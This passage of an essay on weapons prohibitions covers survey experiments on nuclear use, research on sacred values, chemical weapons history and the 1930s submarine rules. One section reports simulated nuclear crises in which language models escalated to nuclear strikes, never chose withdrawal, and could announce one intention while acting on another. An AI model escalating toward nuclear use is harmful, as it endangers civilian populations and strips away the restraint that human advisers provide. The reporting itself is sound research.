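Historians cannot test whether Truman would have used the bomb in Korea if it had been more useful, but experimenters can study a similar question with imaginary crises. They vary one detail of a crisis at random and compare the answers of people who read different versions. If people weigh the norm against the benefits of breaking it, more of them should choose a nuclear strike as its advantages grow, whereas the advantages should make little difference if people rule out nuclear use altogether.

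### A strike on al-Qaeda

Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, asked a sample of Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon in a laboratory in Syria. The United States could destroy the laboratory with conventional or nuclear missiles, and either strike would kill about the same number of civilians. The nuclear strike always had a 90 percent chance of success. The conventional strike had a 90, 70 or 45 percent chance, depending on the version of the scenario.

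When the two strikes were equally likely to work, only about a fifth of participants chose the nuclear one. When the nuclear strike was twice as likely to work, about half did. Most people therefore had some aversion to nuclear weapons, but many set it aside for a better chance of hitting the target. Press and colleagues concluded that the aversion was weak and had few features of a taboo. Those who opposed the strike seemed mainly to fear a precedent that would encourage other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. That reason is closer to Sagan's "tradition" than to a belief that the weapon is wrong in itself.

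The scenario makes a nuclear strike easy to support, since terrorists about to acquire a bomb are an unsympathetic target and cannot yet retaliate. A harder test would have participants weigh the benefits of a strike against harm to a city full of civilians.

### A war with Iran

In July 2015, Sagan and Valentino gave a representative sample of Americans a choice modelled on the one Truman faced in 1945 (*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, 2017). In their scenario, Iran responds to American sanctions by attacking a US warship in the Persian Gulf, and Congress declares war. The president can order troops to march on Tehran, which would kill about 20,000 Americans, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to try to end the war (Stanford News, *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons*, 2017).

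In *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, Sagan and Valentino report that 56 percent of one group preferred the nuclear bomb to the invasion when the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians. Another group read that conventional bombing would kill the same number, and 67 percent preferred that to the invasion. The 11-point difference is a rough measure of aversion to the nuclear weapon itself, because the expected deaths were the same. The 67 percent figure is more troubling for anyone who thinks the rule against attacking civilians restrains the public.

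Sagan and Valentino also raised the expected death toll to 2 million. About 60 percent of participants still said they would approve of the strike if the president ordered it, and Sagan told an audience at Harvard that the share barely changed, according to The Harvard Crimson (2017). But when participants were asked which option they preferred, slightly under half chose the strike. The share preferring a nuclear strike fell to about 40 percent in another version, which offered a negotiated peace that left Iran's supreme leader as a religious figurehead, roughly as the United States left Japan's emperor.

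In another poll Sagan commissioned in 2015, only 46 percent of Americans thought the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had been right. People can evidently condemn an act in general, or in the past, yet choose it when told what it would gain. Many of those who supported the strike also said the Iranian people bore some responsibility for the attack because they had not overthrown their government. They were applying a rival moral idea, that the guilty deserve punishment, to people whom the laws of war protect.

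### More soldiers to save

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) used the same war but varied the gain. The researchers surveyed 2,957 American adults in the autumn of 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The United States would win the ground war in any case, but it would lose another 100, 1,000, 8,000, 20,000 or 40,000 soldiers, depending on the version. One version mentioned no further deaths, only political tension and public opposition at home. In nearly all versions, a nuclear strike would end these losses but kill either 100,000 or 2 million Iranian civilians.

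| Iranian civilians killed by the strike | Support when the story mentioned no American deaths | Support when 40,000 soldiers would die |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 13.8% | 50% |
| 2 million | 14.8% | 35.9% |

Support for the smaller strike more than tripled as the gain grew, as the cost model predicts, yet half the participants refused even at the highest gain. Some of them may have ruled out nuclear use whatever the gain, but researchers can't tell how many from these figures, because someone who only counted deaths, and counted Iranians and Americans equally, would also have refused to kill 100,000 people to save 40,000. To separate the two groups, researchers would need to ask about a strike that saved more lives than it took.

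At the other end of the scale, more than 20 percent preferred a nuclear strike that would save just 100 soldiers. Participants were also less willing to use the bomb to cut American losses from 20,000 to 12,000 than from 8,000 to none, although both strikes would save 8,000 soldiers. Slovic and colleagues attribute this to people feeling the first deaths strongly and each further thousand less.

Support for a strike also varied widely with people's attitudes toward punishment. Slovic and colleagues asked about eight attitudes that they link to a wish to punish, including support for the death penalty and the belief that some people deserve to suffer. Participants who held at least five were almost five times as likely to support a strike as those who held one or none. Republicans supported strikes more than Democrats did, mostly because more of them held these attitudes. Among the most punitive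 participants, 46.7 percent of Democrats and 46.9 percent of Republicans chose the strike that would kill 100,000. If leaders vary this much, a prohibition could depend heavily on who is in office.

Support was lower in 2024 than in 2015. Half of participants chose the smaller strike with 40,000 soldiers at stake, compared with 56 percent in Sagan and Valentino's study, where only 20,000 were at stake. The drop is poor evidence that the taboo has recovered, because the samples differ. The 2024 participants, recruited on Prolific, were mostly well educated, and researchers had balanced them by party.

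### Other publics and other questions

Dill, Sagan and Valentino extended the research from the United States to Britain, France and Israel in *Kettles of Hawks* (2022). Goddard and Larkin summarise this line of work as finding that people prefer conventional weapons, other things being equal, but accept nuclear ones that work better, and that their support falls as more civilians would die. The pattern held in all four countries, but these are all democracies, so the results are weak evidence of how people in Russia or China would answer.

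Carpenter and Montgomery challenged the more pessimistic reading in *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020). They reran the experiment about a war with Iran and added questions about law and ethics, to find out what participants knew and whether moral arguments affected their choices. They concluded that legal and ethical norms against attacking civilians significantly constrain American opinion. In an article carried by Iran Daily, Carpenter later cited the rerun as a reason to expect Americans to worry about civilians in Iranian cities. Goddard and Larkin add that in other experiments, support for nuclear use fell when participants learned about its disadvantages.

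The two sides disagree more about what makes a test fair than about the data. Sagan and Valentino call the public's commitment to civilian protection "shallow", and a norm that works mainly after a reminder does seem shallow. But a president would hear reminders from lawyers, allies and generals, so an experiment without such reminders may understate how much the norm restrains a real decision. It may also understate the pressure from people who want revenge.

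### Why some people refuse to trade

The nuclear experiments measure how many people would accept a gain for breaking the norm, while research on protected values studies people who say that no gain would be enough.

In one experiment in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and four colleagues asked participants to judge a hospital administrator who could either pay a million dollars to save a boy who needed a liver transplant or keep the money for the hospital's other needs. Tetlock calls this a taboo trade-off, because it sets a sacred value, a child's life, against an ordinary one. Participants thought badly of the administrator if he let the boy die, but they also thought worse of him for saving the boy after long reflection than for saving him at once. Some of those who had read about the taboo trade-off were afterwards more willing to volunteer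 for an organ donation campaign, as if they needed to clear their conscience.

The result is hard to explain if people treat a norm as a factor to weigh against a gain, since someone who weighed carefully and reached the right answer would then have done nothing wrong. These participants thought it was wrong to weigh the choice at all, which is easy to explain if people treat a norm as ruling an option out. The officials in Tannenwald's records reacted in much the same way when a colleague raised the use of nuclear weapons.

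In *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (2007), Ginges, Atran and colleagues presented hypothetical peace deals to about 600 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, and to Palestinian refugees and students. Each deal required a concession, such as settlers giving up land or refugees giving up the right of return. Some versions added a large payment. Among participants who considered the issue sacred, the payment increased anger and support for violent opposition. Participants who saw it as open to ordinary bargaining did not react this way.

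*Sacred Values and Conflict over Iran's Nuclear Program* (Dehghani, Atran and colleagues, 2010) found the same reaction in a survey of Iranians. A small minority treated the nuclear programme as sacred, and material incentives to give it up made these people more opposed to a deal. Here the sacred value was having the technology, so protected values can work against a prohibition on making something as well as for it, especially if outsiders seem to be imposing the prohibition on a proud country.

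These studies are good evidence that a larger offer can fail to persuade people, and can even harden their opposition. They are weaker evidence about a prohibition on a useful weapon. In the peace deals, an opponent or a mediator offered money for something sacred, and participants could take the offer as an insult. When a new weapon turns out to be more effective than its engineers expected, the temptation comes from the government's own circumstances and insults no one, so the pride that helps people reject a bribe may not help them reject an advantage. The studies also recorded what people said about hypothetical deals, which they could refuse without giving anything up.

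In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000), Baron and Leshner studied how firm such refusals are. Many people who claimed an absolute value would compromise it when the harm was small or unlikely, and some dropped the claim after trying to think of exceptions. This evidence suggests that most protected values are not absolute, and that people state them as absolute because they have not yet thought of a case that would make them hesitate.

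### Turning a forbidden trade into a tragic one

Tetlock contrasts taboo trade-offs with tragic ones, in which both sides of the choice are sacred. In another version of the hospital story, the administrator could save only one of two boys. Participants accepted that he had to let one boy die, and this time they thought better of him for agonising over the choice.

Someone who wants to break a taboo therefore has a reason to present the act as a tragic choice. In *Thinking the Unthinkable* (2003), Tetlock reports that this can work. Many people oppose a market in human organs, but some softened when told that it was the only way to save certain patients, and that the rules would help poor people buy organs and stop them from selling their own in desperation. They were still judging a market in organs, but now they had to weigh their objection to it against patients' lives.

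The imaginary war with Iran presents a tragic trade-off, because participants weigh foreign lives against the lives of their own soldiers. This may largely explain why these surveys find so little trace of a taboo. None of them offered cheaper oil or territory in return for destroying a city, and probably few people would have accepted. People's willingness to break a norm seems to depend on the kind of gain as well as its size, but the single number T in the repeated game represents only the size.

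Slovic and colleagues tested a related effect, that a terrible option looks better beside a worse one. After the first choice, they told participants that the military had found two targets. A strike on one would kill 100,000 people, and a strike on the other would kill 2 million. Participants could still choose the ground war instead. Those who had earlier seen only the larger strike became more willing to use a nuclear weapon once they could choose the smaller one. The strongest predictors of that choice included agreement that killing 100,000 civilians is "somehow better" than killing 2 million.

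As a "lesser evil," the smaller strike won over people who had rejected the larger one, but adding the larger strike barely changed total support among people who had first considered the smaller one by itself. In the latter group, 31.6 percent supported the smaller strike at first, and 32.2 percent supported a nuclear strike once the larger one was added. Some who had chosen the smaller strike went back to the ground war, but more of them moved up to the larger one. This one-sided effect matters for precise nuclear weapons because their advocates usually compare them with much larger ones.

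### What the public's answers show about leaders

Sagan and Valentino concluded from their survey that public opinion is "unlikely to be a serious constraint on any president" considering nuclear weapons in wartime. This conclusion goes further than their evidence, for several reasons.

The first objection, made by Gelpi and Assaf (2020), is that such experiments use fictitious scenarios without real political stakes or context. They ran their own during the 2016 presidential campaign, using Donald Trump's actual remarks about nuclear weapons. A real war with Iran has since allowed another check. *War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag* (Ramsay and Gallagher, 2026) reviewed American polls from March and April 2026, after the United States and Israel had attacked Iran. Support came close to 50 percent in some early polls but never reached a majority, and it declined after the first week. Majorities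 said that the two countries had attacked before exhausting diplomacy.

In the imaginary war, Iran attacks first, Congress declares war and everyone agrees about the facts. In the actual war, people doubted whether the country should have been fighting at all, and someone who thinks a war is unnecessary has little reason to accept a nuclear strike to finish it. The polls were about the war in general, so they don't show how many Americans would have supported a nuclear strike, but they do show that a scenario can remove much of the opposition a president would face just by specifying who started the war.

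Foreign disapproval has also restrained presidents. Dulles and Eisenhower worried about the reaction of allies and the rest of the world. A researcher writing in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, ran survey experiments in the United States and India to test whether people judge nuclear use more harshly when a foreign country is responsible. People did not judge it more harshly when the country was an ally or partner, and between 37 and 54 percent supported nuclear use by such a country. The experiments covered only two countries, and none of the hypothetical targets had nuclear weapons, but the results suggest that foreign condemnation might be milder than officials in the 1950s expected.

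If that is right, some past restraint depended on leaders overestimating the public penalty. In the cost model, a leader reacts to the penalty he expects, whatever the public would actually do. Eisenhower held back partly because he believed that half of American opinion opposed his policy. A president who reads that 60 percent would approve of a strike on an Iranian city may expect a smaller penalty, so publishing such surveys could weaken the restraint they measure.

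Leaders also differ from the people who answer questionnaires, because they have advisers, hear objections and know that others will hold them responsible. To get evidence closer to leaders, the political scientist Reid Pauly studied declassified records of Cold War games in which American officials acted out international crises (*Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, 2018). The players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against enemies who had none. Goddard and Larkin report that the players worried about retaliation and about a reputation for "warmongering".

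Pauly's officials thus look more restrained than the public, mainly because they worried about the consequences. But players lose nothing when an imaginary army is destroyed, so they had little temptation to break the norm. Their colleagues were also watching, which may have made them more cautious, though colleagues watch real advisers too. I would give the games more weight than the surveys as evidence about officials, and the surveys more weight as evidence about what the public would let a leader do.

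### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

Leaders may soon take some of their advice from AI systems, and defence ministries and intelligence agencies are already exploring this. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash handle a nuclear crisis. Each language model played the leader of a nuclear-armed superpower in six games against each rival model and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

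Both sides moved at the same time each turn. Each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ran from surrender through conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. Payne described them in words, without numbers that would have ranked them. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, to imitate an accident, and told only the side whose action it had changed.

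Payne concluded that the nuclear taboo was "no impediment to nuclear escalation" by the models. Large-scale nuclear attacks on the enemy's homeland were rare but did happen. No model chose accommodation or withdrawal, even when it was losing, and the most any did was reduce the level of violence. When there was no time limit, GPT-5.2 was passive and lost every game, but it won 75 percent of the games that had one. In those games it became willing to launch a strategic nuclear attack when time was running out and defeat was near.

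Something other than the absence of a taboo could explain the models' behavior. Both sides in the game had nuclear weapons, so fear of retaliation should have restrained the models too, but Payne found that credible threats on both sides sped up the conflict. The models may have treated the crisis as a contest to win, since every game produced a winner and no population suffered the results. Pauly's officials also knew that the deaths in their war games were imaginary, yet they held back. Payne also cites Lamparth and colleagues (2024), who found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Newer models, or the same ones with different instructions, could behave differently.

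The finding matters because much of the historical restraint came from staff, as it probably did under Nixon. A taboo operates among a president's officials when nobody drafts the nuclear option, or when the person who raises it meets silence. If an AI system lists a limited nuclear strike among the options, the president has to consider and reject it, so it is no longer ruled out in advance. Slovic and colleagues' results suggest that the order of the options also matters, because people who had first considered only the strike that would kill 2 million became more willing to use nuclear weapons once they were offered a smaller strike.

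An AI adviser could also make it easier to explore nuclear use in secret. General Westmoreland's study for Vietnam needed officers, any of whom might have leaked it. A leader who could get the same analysis from a computer program would need to trust far fewer people.

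## How far the prohibition on chemical weapons has held

Unlike the nuclear taboo, the prohibition on poison gas has a record of violations, so researchers can study what violators said, what consequences they faced and whether others copied them.

### A ban on a weapon nobody had

At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, governments promised not to use shells that spread asphyxiating gas. As Price explains in *The World's Red Line* (2013), delegates wanted to reach at least some agreements, and this one was easy because no army had such shells.

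Price, who wrote the standard book on the gas taboo, thinks accidents like this one explain the taboo better than the weapon's cruelty does. He uses a method he calls genealogy, a term from Nietzsche and Foucault for tracing a moral rule back through chance events and struggles for power, without assuming that the rule exists because it serves a sensible purpose.

In *Norms and Deterrence*, Price and Tannenwald describe another accident after the First World War. The American and British chemical industries wanted tariffs, and the armies' gas departments wanted to avoid closure, so both spread exaggerated accounts of what gas would do in the next war. Opponents of gas were making the same claims, so for a long time nobody contradicted them. The campaign backfired by creating a demand for a ban.

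At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts unanimously advised governments to restrict gas only as they restricted high explosives, by forbidding its use against cities. But the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed a complete ban on first use. He would have settled for less, but the other delegates accepted his proposal because they thought it only repeated the Hague declaration and the Treaty of Versailles. The Washington treaty never took effect, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of gas in war. Price and Tannenwald doubt that governments would have agreed to these bans without the Hague declaration.

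That claim is hard to test, and an early ban is clearly not enough by itself. The same conference in 1899 prohibited dropping explosives from balloons for five years, which did little to restrain later bombing from the air. The gas ban was also supported by the propaganda of the 1920s, and probably by the old belief that poison is a dishonourable weapon, so the nature of gas mattered somewhat.

Price also links the prohibition to ideas of "civilized" conduct. The Hague declaration bound its parties only in wars with one another, and stopped applying if an outsider joined the fighting. He reads it as a rule among states that considered themselves civilized, which left them freer to use gas on everyone else.

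### Mass use, 1915 to 1918

Germany openly released chlorine from cylinders near Ypres in April 1915. The Hague declaration mentioned only projectiles, and Germany also argued that gas was no more cruel than blowing soldiers to pieces with artillery. The attack opened a gap in the Allied line that German commanders were not ready to exploit, and by September Britain was using gas too. Both sides soon had masks. The usual estimate is that gas killed about 90,000 soldiers, roughly one in a hundred of the war's military dead. Germany's main penalty was retaliation, though the Treaty of Versailles later forbade it to make or import gas.

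Soldiers disagreed about whether gas was worse than other weapons. Price contrasts Wilfred Owen's poem "Dulce et Decorum Est", about a man choking on gas, with Remarque's novel *All Quiet on the Western Front*, in which tanks are the greater horror. The strategist B. H. Liddell Hart, who was gassed in the First World War, later recommended gas as more humane than other weapons. In 1926 the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, called it "one of the most humane weapons of warfare". When the US Senate considered the Geneva Protocol, Senator David Reed objected that a ban would force Americans to bayonet and shell "the next savage race" they fought, rather than blind it with gas for an hour. The United States did not join the Protocol until 1975.

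Price thinks civilians feared gas partly because so few of them had experienced it. People grew used to conventional bombing, but gas still seemed new and strange.

### The Second World War

The Geneva Protocol was in practice a promise not to use gas first. It did not forbid making or storing gas, and many governments reserved the right to retaliate with it.

Italy broke that promise in Ethiopia in 1935–36. Gas was very effective against Ethiopian soldiers because they had almost no protection and could not retaliate. Germany had claimed that gas was humane, but Italy instead argued that Ethiopia was "not worthy of the rank of a civilized nation". The League of Nations imposed economic sanctions over the invasion, but lifted them in 1936. Japan used gas in China, which also could not retaliate. China is still asking Japan to destroy the munitions it left behind, and Japan has missed four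 deadlines for doing so, according to Global Times' *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026).

Many people therefore expected gas to be routine in the next European war, but the armies there used almost none on the battlefield. Historians generally say this was because each side threatened to retaliate, governments and the public abhorred gas, and armies were not ready to use it. Price accepts that fear of retaliation largely restrained Hitler, who had no scruples about gassing people in concentration camps.

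Price and Tannenwald nevertheless think the norm contributed in two ways. Legal and moral opposition had kept armies from making gas a normal part of their equipment and training, so their unreadiness was partly an effect of the norm. Tannenwald made the same argument about nuclear weapons in Korea. They also suggest that the norm helps explain why governments feared retaliation with gas more than retaliation with firebombs, since the threat of firebombs did not stop either side from burning cities. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro compared gas with submarine warfare and city bombing, where restraint collapsed, and traced the difference largely to the traditions of each country's armed forces.

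The Pacific war is harder for rationalists to explain. Price and Tannenwald say that the United States faced no threat of retaliation with gas there, and Brigadier General Alden Waitt called gas "the most promising of all weapons for overcoming cave defenses". American forces still did not use it against Japanese troops in caves and tunnels. President Roosevelt detested gas but Truman apparently did not, and Price wonders whether the United States would have used it after another year or two of island fighting. A rationalist can reply that until May 1945 a gas attack in the Pacific might have started a gas war in Europe, and that flamethrowers also worked against caves.

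The non-use of gas in the Second World War later became an argument for the norm. When American senators debated Iraq's gas attacks in the 1980s, they remarked that even Hitler had not used such weapons, so the weapons must be especially bad. Hitler had held back largely out of fear, but forty years later politicians treated his restraint as moral evidence. This is one way a habit can turn into an obligation, a step that Tannenwald's account of repetition leaves unexplained.

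### Iraq and the 1993 Convention

Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran in the 1980s, and in March 1988 against its own Kurdish citizens in the town of Halabja, where it killed thousands. Gas helped Iraq break up attacks by large numbers of poorly protected Iranian infantry. The government did not admit using chemical weapons until the last year of the war, when it said that it supported the general rule against them but had a "right to defend itself". In July 1988 the foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, told reporters, "You are living on a civilized continent." He was claiming an exemption on the grounds that Italy had used to deny Ethiopia protection.

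Iraq faced almost no consequences for its chemical attacks at the time. The Reagan administration played them down, and other governments largely ignored them. Price thinks this followed an old pattern in which industrial states quietly tolerated the use of gas outside their own part of the world. Another explanation is that Washington did not want Iraq to lose to Iran.

States later responded with the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which forbids them to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons. It also created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to carry out inspections. The convention has 193 members, none of which has withdrawn, and the United States finished destroying the last declared stockpile in 2023.

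The Convention extended the norm against using chemical weapons to a ban on making and possessing them. Rationalists have a good case that states' interests explain this step, since the great powers gave up gas when they had better conventional weapons and, in most cases, nuclear ones. Poorer states saw the bargain differently, and several Arab governments refused to join while Israel kept its undeclared nuclear arsenal, because they regarded gas as a cheap deterrent. They objected that other weapons of mass destruction were not banned too, but they did not claim that using gas was acceptable, so their refusal left the norm against use intact.

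### Syria

On 21 August 2013 rockets carrying sarin, a nerve agent, hit the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus and killed as many as 1,400 people. The government and the rebels each denied responsibility. President Obama threatened air strikes, and Syria then joined the Convention and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals for destruction.

In a blog post that October, Price (2013) argued that the attack had strengthened the taboo. He held that whether a norm survives a breach depends on how the violator justifies the act and how others respond. Both Syrian sides had treated gas as something no legitimate government would use, the outcry was far greater than in the 1980s, and no other states were rushing to copy the attack. No outside power threatened force until gas was used, although other weapons had already killed more than 100,000 people. That is hard to explain if governments respond only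 to the scale of harm.

Others thought this showed what was wrong with the taboo. John Mueller, a political scientist, doubted that gas was any worse than rifles, and Carpenter worried that condemning gas made other ways of killing civilians look acceptable. Price also did not think death by gas was necessarily more horrible, and he accepted that the taboo had helped make "conventional" weapons seem normal. But he defended the norm as a limit that people had managed to enforce, and asked what would have been done for Syrians without it.

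Later evidence undercut his optimism about Syria. According to Ukraine's Permanent Representation to the OPCW (*Statement by the Delegation of Ukraine at the 111th session*, 2026), OPCW investigators concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder on the town of Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring dozens of civilians. Syria had joined the Convention three years earlier. Chlorine sinks into the basements where people shelter from bombs. A ban on making chemical weapons can remove sarin, which has no other use, but any government may still own chlorine because industry and waterworks need it.

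Syria also cheated on the ban by concealing weapons. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that, that August, the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs the old government had never declared. Inspectors learned of the bombs because Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024 and his successors cooperated.

Syria faced real penalties, but they did not stop the attacks. The United States launched missiles at Syrian bases in 2017 and, with Britain and France, in 2018. The OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. They restored them in July 2026, after the change of government, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). Assad stayed in power for eleven years after Ghouta, until an uprising removed him.

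### Tear gas in Ukraine

Police may use tear gas, but the Convention forbids it as a method of warfare. Ukraine says Russian troops drop it from drones into Ukrainian trenches to force soldiers into the open, where other weapons can hit them. Ukraine's delegation to the OPCW said that such attacks were not widespread in 2022, but increased when Russia failed to win quickly and again after its army received a new gas grenade, the RG-Vo, at the end of 2023. Ukraine counts 14,000 incidents, including 3,000 in which soldiers needed medical attention, as Quell reports in *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops* (2026).

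Independent laboratories have confirmed only a few of the alleged uses of toxic chemicals in Ukraine. OPCW (2024) reported that a grenade and soil from a Ukrainian trench contained CS, a common tear gas. OPCW (2025) reported CS in grenades from three incidents in October 2024, and a third report followed in June 2025. The OPCW did not identify who had used the gas in any of the three reports.

In November 2026 Ukraine published its investigation of an attack near the village of Illinka on 20 September 2024 and blamed Russian forces. According to UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results*, the investigators traced the type of grenade from a Russian state factory through a military arsenal to the front. The OPCW's staff found that the investigators had handled evidence in line with the organisation's standards, but did not themselves attribute the attack,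 as Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?* (2026) explains. The case against Russia is strong for this attack, but for the total of 14,000 it depends on the word of Ukraine, which is at war with Russia.

Russian diplomats still feel they must deny that their forces use toxic chemicals, though some soldiers seem willing to publicize it. Russia also accuses Ukraine of using them. *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Russia's envoy called a key piece of evidence, a Telegram post, a fabrication. The University of Navarra's *The use of Riot Control Agents* notes that a Russian battalion commander, Vladislav Vodolazsky, claimed in May 2023 to have dropped chemical grenades on Ukrainian soldiers. The video that Ukraine's investigators used came from a pro-Russian channel.

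The penalties have grown slowly. The United States imposed sanctions in 2024 over tear gas and chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. The OPCW has not confirmed that chloropicrin was used in Ukraine. The European Union has extended its sanctions scheme on chemical weapons until 2031. Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council in 2023 by a single vote, receiving 65. It received 51 votes in 2025 and 46 in November 2026, according to TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote*. The day after the 2026 vote, 34 countries and the EU called on Russia to stop.

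None of this has visibly reduced the attacks. Ukraine's count rose from more than 12,500 in March 2026 to more than 14,000 in November, or very roughly 190 more attacks a month. Russia has already lost its seat and its reputation, so in the cost model using another grenade adds almost nothing to the penalty, which therefore does little to prevent further violations.

Tear gas has also been a borderline case. The United States used it openly in Vietnam, partly to drive fighters out of tunnels, and maintained that the Geneva Protocol did not cover it. The 1993 Convention settled that question by banning tear gas as a method of warfare. Russia still uses a similar tactic but, now that the text is clear, does not argue that it is legal.

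Britain accuses Russia of breaking the central part of the rule as well. The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* lists the use of a Novichok nerve agent in England in 2018, which led to one death, and the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020 and, very probably, in 2024. Russia denies these accusations too. The poisonings were attempts to kill particular people, and secrecy was part of the advantage, so they are weak evidence of whether an army would use nerve agents in battle.

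### Fear of retaliation or revulsion

On the rationalist reading, gas works poorly against troops with masks and is dangerous to use against an enemy that has gas of its own. If that is right, we would expect governments to use it only against people who have neither masks nor gas. The table compares the main wars.

| War | Could the enemy reply with gas? | Gas on the battlefield? |
|---|---|---|
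| Western Front, 1915 | Not for five months | Yes |
| Ethiopia, 1935–36 | No | Yes |
| China, 1937–45 | No | Yes |
| Europe, 1939–45 | Yes | Almost none |
| Pacific islands, 1942–45 | Not seriously | No |
| Korea, 1950–53 | No | No |
| Vietnam, 1965–73 | No | Tear gas only |
| Iran and Iraq, 1980–88 | Hardly | Yes |
| Syria, from 2013 | Hardly | Yes |

Armies have begun using lethal gas on a large scale only against enemies that could not immediately respond in kind, so fear of retaliation explains much of the restraint. It does not explain why the stronger side refrained from using lethal gas in the Pacific, Korea and Vietnam, where it could have done so without fear of the same in return. Price says there have been scores of such wars.

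Ideas about civilization do not explain the use of chemical weapons as neatly as Price suggests. The victims he describes as outside the club of civilized nations were also unable to retaliate, so the use of gas in Ethiopia and in Iraq's war with Iran fits either explanation equally well. The Pacific war distinguishes the two, because many Americans regarded the Japanese as savages, yet the United States did not use gas against them. Iraq got away with using gas when a great power found it useful, and explaining that requires no theory about civilization.

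The rationalists' best reply is that a rich army with napalm, artillery and aircraft gains little from gas, so even a small penalty will keep it from using any. The governments that did use gas after 1945 mostly lacked such weapons or had no better option left, as seems to have been the case for Russia's army in the trenches in Ukraine. This explains much of the American record, but not why armies developed the alternatives and neglected gas, which many officers in the 1940s thought worth developing. I think fear of retaliation and the availability of other weapons explain most of the restraint, while the norm helped determine which weapons armies had ready when war came.

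Price puts a good deal of weight on governments' denials that they used gas. In an interview for the history programme BackStory (*Segment from Rules of Engagement*), he says these denials helped to confirm that using gas was aberrant. That is right as far as it goes, but a government that cares nothing for the norm will still deny a breach to avoid sanctions. Denial therefore shows that other people hold the norm, not that the violator does, and the norm plainly did not restrain Iraq, Syria or Russia.

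The excuses governments give are better evidence. In 1915 Germany argued that gas was an acceptable weapon. In 1988 Iraq accepted the rule but cited an emergency as its excuse. Russia now accepts the rule, denies breaking it and accuses its enemy of doing so. Over a century, governments have stopped arguing that gas is acceptable, so in the terms Zimmermann and colleagues use, nobody now attacks the norm's core claim. Yet thousands of attacks have been alleged over the same period, which suggests that a norm can restrain governments only weakly even when almost nobody challenges it.

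### What would count as the norm's death

The claim that the norm is alive cannot be tested if both restraint and violation followed by denial count as evidence for it. Price's account offers a way to avoid this problem, because he says that violations become routine unless someone upholds the norm when others break it. He reports a common view that the Bush administration did more damage to the taboo on torture than Syria did to the taboo on gas, because many governments were ready to follow the American example.

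The norm would be breaking down if a major power openly used lethal gas and defended it as an ordinary weapon, as Germany did, or if other governments were indifferent to such use, as they were in the 1980s. Another sign would be armies buying gas and training with it in case their enemies did the same, and states might leave the Convention to do so. By late 2026 none of this had happened openly, though Britain has called for an investigation of alleged chemical attacks in Sudan, where the reports suggest more systematic use.

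For someone who cares mainly about the victims, a simpler test is whether armies that would benefit from using gas still refrain. A norm could pass all of Price's tests and fail this one for years if violators kept lying and other governments kept objecting but did little. If Ukraine's count is even roughly right, the prohibition on tear gas in war has already failed this test with the Russian army.

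## What happened to other prohibitions when the gains from breaking them rose

Most armies that did not use gas had other weapons that served them about as well, so gas is a poor test of whether people keep a prohibition on something they badly want. Submarines and land mines are better tests. Governments agreed in the 1930s not to sink merchant ships without warning, and many gave up anti-personnel mines in 1997. In both cases, a war or the fear of one later made the forbidden act look much more valuable.

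### The submarine rules of 1930 and 1936

In the First World War, German submarines sank merchant ships without warning, which helped bring the United States into the war. The naval powers later tried to outlaw the practice. lagen.nu's *London Treaty on Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armaments, 1930* reproduces the rule they adopted, Article 22, which held submarines to the same law as surface warships. Neither could sink a merchant ship before putting its passengers, crew and papers in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as safe only if land or another vessel was close enough in the weather at the time.

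Most of the treaty expired at the end of 1936, but Article 22 had no time limit. A November 1936 protocol repeated the article word for word and opened it to other states. Britain, the United States and Japan signed on 6 November and Germany accepted it on 23 November, according to the UK government's *Procès-Verbal relating to the Rules of Submarine Warfare*. More than 40 states had accepted it by the time war broke out.

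The rule was clear, but obeying it made submarines much less effective. A submarine has no room for another ship's crew, and it is slow and fragile on the surface. Its main advantage is that its target cannot see it, and a commander lost that advantage by surfacing to give a warning. States could keep their submarines, but they had promised not to use them in the way that had worked best against trade.

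### How three navies abandoned the rules

Karl Dönitz, who commanded the German submarines, testified at his trial in Nuremberg that his first orders copied the protocol almost word for word. The tribunal's judgment, reproduced on the history website PHDN, lists the changes that followed. On 21 September 1939, less than three weeks after Britain entered the war, German submarines were ordered to attack all ships sailing without lights in the English Channel. On 17 October Dönitz ordered attacks without warning on all enemy merchant ships.

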